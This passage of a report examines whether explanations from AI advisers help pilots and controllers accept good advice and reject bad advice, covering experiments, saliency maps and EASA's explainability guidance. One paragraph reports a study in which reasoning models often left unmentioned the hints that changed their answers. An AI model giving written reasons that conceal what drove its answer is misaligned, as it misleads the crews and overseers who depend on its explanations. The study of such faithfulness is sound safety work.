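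At low transparency, students saw how much weight the Recommender gave each criterion. At high transparency, they also saw its score for each vehicle and the conditions it had included. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph, so a student could catch the error by comparing the two. But some correct recommendations also contained a mistake too small to change the answer, so a student who found a mistake still had to work out whether it mattered.

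In the first experiment, with 73 students, high transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 92 per cent, an effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Rejection of wrong advice was slightly lower than at low transparency, but the difference was not significant. The second experiment, with 88 students, gave similar results.

The table sets out the controlled comparisons, with *d* for the size of an effect in standard deviations.

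| More transparency compared with less | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship task, confidence figure | No clear change (*d* = 0.15) | No clear change; slightly more accepted (*d* = 0.29) | Not reported |
| Drone task, first experiment | More accepted (*d* = 0.43) | No clear change; slightly more accepted | No clear change |
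| Drone task, second experiment | More accepted (*d* = 0.46) | No clear change | Shorter (*d* = 0.27) |
| Six drone experiments combined | More accepted | No clear change | Shorter |

The last row comes from Tatasciore and colleagues' combined analysis of these two experiments and four earlier ones from the same research programme. In that analysis, transparency also lowered workload, raised trust, and made people more inclined to agree with the Recommender whether it was right or wrong.

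In part of each experiment, students could choose the level of transparency. The researchers hoped that people who asked for an explanation would read it more carefully. Students asked for high transparency on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, mostly when they found the mission difficult. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never asked for high transparency. Students' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose the level than when it was fixed at either setting.

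The first experiment also varied the stakes by cutting the students' bonus more heavily for errors on missions marked as high-risk. The higher stakes affected neither their accuracy nor how often they asked for more information, whereas a larger bonus had reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments.

### Why accuracy can rise without more errors being caught

Tatasciore and colleagues describe the combined result as more accurate use of automation. The measure behind this is sensitivity, which comes from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of right advice a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then sensitivity *d*′ and bias *c* are

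*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to accept advice. In the first drone experiment, average bias went from −0.30 at low transparency to −0.48 at high transparency. Someone with the average bias and the average acceptance of right advice would have accepted about 28 per cent of wrong advice at low transparency and 33 per cent at high. These figures illustrate the change in bias but are not the students' actual averages, because putting averages into the formula does not give the average of individual results. Such a person's sensitivity would have risen slightly, from about 1.75 to 1.85, even though they caught fewer errors.

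These experiments give some reason to expect that transparency makes people more likely to accept correct advice, which a pilot needs to do after an expectation error, such as the one about HOLD on Asiana 214. They give little reason to expect it to help with system errors, where the pilot has to reject what the automation reports. But the experiments tested advice, and none of the participants was surprised by a machine already doing something unexpected.

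### The reliance calculation

An invented example shows how far an average can mislead. Suppose a cockpit assistant is right 90 per cent of the time. Explanations raise the acceptance of right advice from 80 to 95 per cent, and of wrong advice from 40 to 50 per cent. Assume that every rejection of wrong advice leads to a right decision and every rejection of right advice to a wrong one. (The ship experiment shows that the first assumption can fail.)

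| Out of 100 decisions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 85.5 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 90.5 |

With the explanations, correct decisions rise from 78 to 90.5 per cent and sensitivity rises from about 1.1 to 1.6, but the share of errors caught falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The explanations would look like a clear success in a study that reported only accuracy or sensitivity.

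In general, let *r* be the share of advice that is right, and let Δ*a* and Δ*b* be the increases in acceptance of right and wrong advice. The share of correct decisions changes by

*r*Δ*a* − (1 − *r*)Δ*b*.

With *r* = 0.9, a one-percentage-point increase in acceptance affects overall accuracy nine times as much when the advice is right as when it is wrong. If the explanations were so persuasive that people accepted every piece of wrong advice, and so caught no errors, they would still make 85.5 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 78 per cent without explanations.

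In every 100 decisions, the explanations prevent 13.5 rejections of correct advice and add one acceptance of wrong advice. They therefore reduce total harm only if accepting wrong advice does less than 13.5 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

For a diversion, rejecting a good airport may delay landing by a few minutes, while accepting one that cannot take the aircraft could be far more than 13.5 times as bad. For a stall warning, *k* could well be below 1, because a crew that rejects a true warning can lose the aircraft, as Air France 447 showed. Extra acceptance would then be worth having. A designer therefore needs the two acceptance rates separately and an estimate of *k* for the particular kind of advice.

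Small experiments are also much more likely to find the benefit than the harm. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 80 to 95 per cent, researchers would need about 76 decisions on correct advice in each group. Detecting the rise from 40 to 50 per cent would take about 388 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, each group would need about 85 decisions in total for the first result and nearly 3,900 for the second, assuming each decision comes from a different person. Researchers can reduce the second total by making the advice wrong more often, but people may then become more suspicious of it than they would be in service.

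### Saliency maps

The evidence shows that the effect of saliency maps, the heat maps that mark the influential parts of an image, also depends on whether the system is right. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 experiments and interviews on how well people worked with these maps. Of the 47 that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm, with some studies counted more than once because their results varied between conditions. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of performance.

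The effect of saliency maps seems to depend on the task. Some studies asked people to judge the AI, for example by predicting its mistakes or discovering that it had relied on an irrelevant feature, and the maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong. Other studies asked people to classify the image themselves with the AI's help, which is closer to what a pilot does with advice. In those studies, the maps helped only when the AI was right.

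Müller also found cases in which saliency maps led people to copy the AI's errors. In one medical study, the maps misled experts into seeing disease in normal images. In another, people with saliency maps agreed more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the AI's output, but not how the AI interpreted them. If a runway camera system mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the map may highlight the edges of the taxiway, and a pilot could reasonably conclude that the system is using the right part of the image. An engineer with hundreds of such maps might notice that the system always relies on the edges and ignores the runway markings. There is therefore a stronger case for using saliency maps to find faults before a system enters service than for showing them to pilots in flight. The maps may also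 be useful in training, since they consistently helped people learn to tell similar categories apart.

Only six of the 68 studies used experts from the relevant field. Those who classified medical or sonar images were usually no more accurate with the maps than without them.

### Heat maps for air traffic controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested another kind of heat map with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed course changes to keep aircraft apart. The plain display showed only the algorithm's solution, while the heat map also showed the alternative paths it had tried, coloured green if they kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart and red if not.

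This is a contrastive explanation, and it contains more information than a saliency map. A controller who wonders why an aircraft should turn right can see whether a left turn would enter a red area.

Each participant had one practice scenario and one recorded scenario with each display. The researchers estimated mental workload from brain activity and asked participants about their willingness to use the tool and its expected effect on work. Workload was lower with the heat map (*p* = 0.034) and willingness to use it was higher (*p* = 0.048). The expected effect on work did not differ significantly between the displays (*p* = 0.62).

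In interviews, however, the experts preferred the plain display and worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide important information. Students liked the heat map more. Both groups saw more use for it in training and planning than in live control.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but they don't report errors, decision times or any test of whether controllers rejected a bad solution. Lower workload could mean that controllers understood the solution more easily, or that they checked it less. Brain activity alone cannot show which, just as pilots' trust ratings could not show whether they would catch bad advice.

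### From students to trained crews

Twelve of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used students or other non-experts. Only four used experts, who in two cases were car drivers. Students in the drone experiments were still improving when the session ended, and in the second experiment high transparency improved sensitivity only among those who had it in the last block of missions. Experienced operators might therefore benefit more than beginners from the same display.

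Professional experience did not give reliable protection in the few studies that tested it, although pilots also have knowledge that allows them to recognise a bad recommendation. In the review, the nuclear operators noticed less with separate screens, and airline pilots assessing proposed diversions from the ground checked the proposals less when the planner was more transparent. Checking less saves effort, but it removes a safeguard when the planner is wrong.

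The experiments made it easier to stay alert to errors than a real cockpit would. The adviser was wrong on about one in five or one in eight recommendations, the researchers had warned students that it was imperfect, and students learned the outcome after every decision. A certified system would fail far less often, and a pilot might never learn that a rejected recommendation had been right. The students also had no other tasks, whereas a crew has to fly the aircraft, talk to controllers and deal with whatever caused the problem. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which transparency did not offset the effects of extra tasks or severe time pressure.

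Pilots have more to lose than the students' bonus, and they train together in cross-checking, so they could be better at catching errors. No experiment in either review shows whether they are, because none gave airline crews rare wrong advice during a demanding flight, with and without an explanation.

### The cost in reading time

Extra information slowed people down in only some studies. Among the studies of proposals in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, two found faster responses with more transparency, one found slower responses and one found no difference. Correct decisions were also faster with more transparency in the drone experiments combined. Müller found that saliency maps could slow people down and overload them, although only ten of the 68 studies measured time.

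The average decision time in the drone experiment includes only correct decisions. With advice that is right 80 per cent of the time, about five in six correct decisions consist of accepting good advice. The average is therefore a poor measure of how long people take to find an error, which requires comparing the map with the graph and working out whether the difference matters. People may even have been faster because they made that comparison less often.

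For a crew, this checking time could be the larger problem. In the Asiana time budget, a message at 500 feet left four to eight seconds to spare after allowing three seconds to read it. If the display took six seconds to read, one to five seconds would remain, before any time spent checking the message against another instrument. The students in the drone task, by contrast, had up to 30 seconds for each decision.

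One way to save time is to have operators do the reading before the advice appears. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked online volunteers to approve or abort simulated landings on Mars. Some first studied satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. All gave their own judgement before they saw the AI's. In one phase, with 90 volunteers, the AI was always right. In another, with 90 more, it was right 60 per cent of the time and failed under a condition they did not know about.

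Those who had studied the situation first made better judgements before and after seeing the AI's advice, and they were better at recognising when the AI failed. Several Munich pilots likewise preferred to form their own view before seeing a recommendation. But the volunteers had no time limit, and studying the early information took time. A crew could prepare like this for a planned approach or a possible diversion. If the airspeed readings fail without warning, the crew can draw only on what they already know about the flight, such as the pitch and thrust that were holding the aircraft level a moment before.

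## What European regulators ask of explanations on the flight deck

A manufacturer that wants to put an AI assistant into a European airliner has to convince EASA that the assistant is safe. In its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024), EASA describes the evidence it expects for systems that learn from data and stop learning before they enter service. This includes "operational explainability", meaning explanations for the people who use the system rather than for developers and accident investigators.

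The paper does not cover the autopilots involved in the Asiana accident and the MD-88 climb, because they follow written rules. Such equipment falls under EASA's general flight-deck requirement, CS 25.1302, which aims to keep the design from causing crew errors and to help crews manage the errors they still make. This older requirement therefore covers messages about silent mode changes, for which reasons are easiest to generate.

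### Levels of authority

EASA classifies an AI system by how much authority it leaves to the user, where authority means being able to make decisions without the other side's approval.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | EASA's example | Explanations for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Better display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules |
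| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Suggesting the best diversion | Yes |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the user can cross-check every decision | Full | Configuring the aircraft for landing | Yes |
| 2B | Makes some decisions under supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Yes |
| 3A | Decides alone unless the user overrides it after an alert | Limited | One person on the ground managing several drones | Yes, with guidance to follow |
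| 3B | Decides alone | None | Fully autonomous flight | No, as there is no user |

Each system has one permanent level, based on its highest capability. A manufacturer that is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

The boundary between Levels 1A and 1B matters most for explanations. EASA places it where the system starts to support a decision. An assistant that displayed "Airspeeds disagree" would probably be Level 1A, since it only analyses information, while one that displayed "Reject take-off" would be Level 1B because it recommends an action. But a wrong description of the aircraft's state can mislead a pilot as badly as a wrong recommendation. In the Munich study, the continuous support's red highlight pushed pilots towards Hanover, even though a manufacturer might argue that the support was Level 1A because it only highlighted weak points.

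### The objectives applied to a diversion assistant

EASA lists ten objectives for operational explainability, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. In the table, they apply to an imaginary assistant that recommends diverting to Hanover after Hamburg airport closes.

| Objective | What the manufacturer should do | For the diversion assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Determine how far each output needs explaining | The recommendation needs a reason; a plain list of airports may not |
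| EXP-11 | Make explanations clear and unambiguous | Avoid symbols like the IPAS arrows, which some pilots took for forecasts |
| EXP-12 | Let the user judge whether the decision is appropriate | Show the criteria, their weights and the source of the data |
| EXP-13 | Fit the detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust | One line in an emergency, a full comparison in cruise |
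| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised | A setting for short or long reasons |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations appear | Show the main reason with the recommendation |
| EXP-16 | Provide explanations or further detail on request | A button that compares Hanover with Berlin |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid | Name the factors that really put Hanover first |
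| EXP-18 | Train users to handle warnings about operating conditions and low confidence | A procedure for comparing airports by hand |
| EXP-19 | Warn of unsafe operating conditions in time for the user to act | "Crosswind outside tested range" |

EXP-12 comes closest to what a pilot needs when the advice is wrong. EASA suggests six things an explanation might contain: the goal, the assumptions and context of the system's training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made, and its data sources. A captain might want to know about the trade-offs, for example that Hanover ranks first partly because it is cheaper for the airline.

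None of EASA's six examples would necessarily have exposed the missing traffic data at Hanover, because they describe what the system used. EASA presents them only as a first set, so a manufacturer could add a seventh covering relevant facts the system has not checked.

The guidance on trust under EXP-13 is more worrying. EASA observes that users who trust a system might accept a less detailed explanation, while distrustful users might want more detail. This may well describe how people behave, but designing explanations this way would leave the pilots who are least inclined to check the system with the least information for doing so. EASA does recognise that a good explanation can lower trust, for instance by warning of a malfunction.

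EXP-14 and EXP-16 depend on users asking for what they need, but several of the German pilots forgot they could ask. In the drone experiments, being able to ask did not improve students' decisions. The system therefore has to show a reason for doubting its advice without waiting for the user to ask.

### Explaining before, during or after an action

EXP-15 leaves the timing to the manufacturer, but EASA offers guidance for before, during and after the system acts. The crew should be informed before any action that affects the conduct of the flight. EASA's example is lowering the landing gear, which changes the aircraft's performance. Telling the crew beforehand also helps to avoid startling them. Information about long-term strategy can come while the system is acting. Explanations can come afterwards in several cases, including time-critical situations, where EASA sees "no need or benefit"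 in a real-time explanation.

The advice conflicts when an action affects the flight immediately and leaves little time. Suppose a Level 2 assistant starts a turn to avoid another aircraft. The turn changes the flight path, so the crew should hear about it first, but the situation is urgent, so they should get the explanation later. A designer can resolve this by having the assistant announce the action before the turn ("turning right") and give the reason afterwards ("traffic ahead at the same altitude"). The pilots in the Cranfield interviews similarly wanted their assistant to announce what it was about to do.

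EASA does not apply this distinction consistently. Its guidance on detail recommends concise explanations in more time-critical situations so that users can follow the system's actions. This implies that users get some explanation at the time. EASA also does not define "time-critical" in seconds. Air France 447 had one window of 46 seconds and another of about six. A designer who treated the whole event as time-critical would withhold a message that could have fitted into the first window.

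EASA relies on training for explanations before the flight. Pilots learn how the system works and later use that knowledge to work out for themselves why it did something. EASA calls this "latent explainability". An airline could also tell its crews in advance about any settings it has customised.

Pilots already depend on this kind of knowledge when they use ordinary autopilots. In Mauro and colleagues' survey it was often not enough, and in Pizziol and colleagues' simulator it was not enough even for pilots who had just rehearsed the conflicts. The Munich briefing on what the software left out was also not enough for most pilots who received only recommendations.

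Systems that learn from data have no short list of rules to teach, so training is probably better suited to knowledge that applies across cases, such as which data the system lacks or which pitch and thrust to set when the airspeed readings fail. The crew of flight 447 needed to know those pitch and thrust settings more than what the computers were doing.

### Warnings at the edge of the system's competence

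EXP-18 and EXP-19 depend on the system monitoring itself. Under three earlier objectives, EASA expects the system to check whether its inputs and outputs stay within specified limits and whether its confidence is high enough. The limits on the inputs form the "operational design domain", the conditions under which the manufacturer guarantees the AI component's performance.

EASA wants the monitor to check the distribution of the inputs as well as the range of each one. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on crosswinds of up to 30 knots on dry runways but only up to 15 knots on wet ones. A crosswind of 25 knots on a wet runway would pass a check of each value separately, even though the model has never met that combination. EASA allows for such cases by letting the permitted range of one quantity depend on another. The assistant could then display:

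*This crosswind on a wet runway is outside the tested range. Compare airports manually.*

A warning like this can help with a system error because it shows pilots when to stop relying on the advice, even if they do not understand the model. But a monitor cannot flag a quantity that the system never receives. When Hamburg closed, the weather, fuel and runway data for Hanover could all have been ordinary. To cover this case, the manufacturer would have had to foresee it and include the sudden closure of a large airport in the system's declared limits. The software could then have warned about other diverted flights without any traffic data, because it had the information that Hamburg had closed.

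False sensor readings can also slip through if they look normal, as two airspeeds that agree but are both wrong would.

The confidence check has a different weakness, which is that users may not know what to do with a percentage, as in the ship experiment. EXP-18 calls for procedures to address this. A rule such as "below 70 per cent, compare at least two airports before choosing" would give the number a practical meaning, although researchers would still have to test whether crews follow it.

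### Valid and faithful explanations

In EXP-17, a single sentence, EASA states that the manufacturer should ensure that the explanation of each relevant output is valid. EASA describes how a manufacturer might comply on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not on validity, so manufacturers have no agreed test or pass mark for it.

Validity includes faithfulness, which an engineer can check exactly when the software uses a simple formula to score diversion airports. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10, with weights of 0.4 for fuel, 0.3 for the runway and 0.3 for ground transport.

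| | Weight | Hanover | Berlin | Contribution to Hanover's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 0.4 | 7 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Runway | 0.3 | 9 | 6 | +0.9 |
| Ground transport | 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 7.9 | 7.4 | +0.5 |

The explanation "Hanover because Berlin's runway is worse" is faithful, because Berlin would lead by 0.4 if the two runways scored the same. "Hanover because of its good ground transport" would sound just as sensible to a pilot, but although the transport there is good, it contributed nothing to Hanover's lead.

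A neural network has no such table, but engineers can apply the same test by changing the factor named in the explanation, running the model again and checking whether the recommendation changes. The changes have to be realistic, because a strange combination of inputs may push the model outside its operating domain and make the result meaningless. The number of tests depends on how rare unfaithful explanations should be. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is unfaithful, engineers would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, since 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> is about 0.05.

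Language models pose a further problem because they write their reasons as text, with no guarantee that these reasons caused the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The same method would suit a cockpit assistant. An engineer could add "the captain prefers Hanover" to the prompt and check whether the assistant switches to Hanover while citing only the weather.

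An explanation can faithfully describe a model's reasoning and still repeat a false measurement, as some of the hypothetical messages for flight 447 would have done. If EASA proposes a test for validity, it will have to decide whether an explanation must also match the aircraft's actual state. Checking this would require comparing the explanation with independent data, not only testing the model.

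### What is binding in October 2026

Issue 02 is guidance that EASA describes in the document as not yet definitive, but it can still become legally binding for a particular aircraft. EASA reports that it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a single project. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has drawn on EASA's framework for its own special condition on machine learning.

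The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, amends the Union's basic aviation law, and EASA is now turning the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into general aviation rules. This work builds on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Published guidance |
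| NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment | 10 November 2025 | Proposal; EASA is preparing its responses to comments |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments were due by 12 August 2026 |
| Second notice of proposed amendment | Planned for 2026 | Will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation |

NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, would move explanations from guidance towards regulation. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120mAGL, a specification on human-centred design covers operational explainability, shared situational awareness and error management. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but, according to the same summary, excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. AVweb reported in September that the comment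 period had closed in March and the second proposal was still to come.

The European Cockpit Association, which speaks for pilots' unions, wants stricter limits than EASA's objectives impose. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that humans must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical work. But a manufacturer could meet EASA's objectives with a neural network that no pilot could follow in detail, so long as the explanations served the pilot's task.

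Proposed Issue 03 covers more kinds of system, adding Level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error with rewards) and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge (EASA, 2026). A blog essay on its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft also covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their function may be. According to the essay, the draft still separates explanations for users from those for developers and investigators.

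Surprise becomes a severe problem again at Level 3A, because the person in charge does not follow the operation continuously and steps in only after an alert. The MD-88 captain had at least been watching his own climb, but this person may need an account of the last several minutes to understand the reason for the alert.

Slides by EASA's representative Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show that the agency is also moving over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its guidance on human factors. That should make it easier to treat over-reliance as something to design against and measure in a simulator.

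The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a less detailed approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), also non-binding, contains no counterpart to EASA's ten objectives on explanations for users. The Roadmap favours introducing AI step by step within the existing safety system, distinguishes between models that stop learning before they enter service and models that continue to learn, and warns against describing AI as if it were a person. The two authorities are closer on ordinary cockpit equipment, because the FAA has its own rule 25.1302, which requires the equipment's behaviour to be predictable and unambiguous to the crew.

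### Proof that crews can reject bad advice

None of the ten objectives requires a manufacturer to show that explanations help crews recover when the system is wrong. EXP-12 comes closest, because it requires that the user be able to judge whether a decision is appropriate. But EASA's suggested way of complying covers the content of the explanation and doesn't mention testing with wrong advice. A manufacturer could list the goal, the weights and the data sources and have pilots confirm that they find these useful. The evidence from ratings suggests that pilots might well confirm this and still follow the system when it wrongly recommends Hanover.

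Other parts of Issue 02 cover errors, failures and the overall safety assessment, and they could also require a demonstration of recovery. The manufacturer must describe scenarios in which the AI does not perform as expected, and must involve users in validating the system. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) also advises other authorities to ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and whether the human's expected role is realistic in them. These questions are sensible, but EASA gives no numerical criteria for answering them.

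This missing measurement could weaken the whole safety case. In the same paper, EASA says that assurance effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. A manufacturer of a diversion assistant would naturally argue that the risk is moderate because the pilot decides and will reject bad advice. If pilots accept most of the bad advice, that argument fails, and the system needs stricter assurance than its level of authority suggests.

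An aircraft programme could afford a direct test. Pilots would fly a realistic diversion in which the assistant gave one wrong recommendation, and only half of them would see its explanation. If half the pilots accepted the bad advice without the explanation and a quarter accepted it with the explanation, the manufacturer would need about 58 pilots in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or 116 in total, compared with 32 in the Munich study. A second set of flights with correct advice would show whether the explanation merely made pilots suspicious of all the assistant's advice.

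Proposed Issue 03 may give manufacturers a reason to collect such results. According to mefby, a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, within firm limits. But a system can improve safety overall and still reduce it when its advice is wrong, as in the earlier reliance calculation, so EASA would need to see the results for wrong advice separately before granting the reduction.

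Some evidence could also come after the assistant enters service. Under EXP-09, manufacturers must provide a way to record the system's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the crew. If the records included which explanations the crew had seen, an airline could check what crews did on flights where the advice proved wrong. Such flights should be rare, so it might take years of use to collect enough of them.
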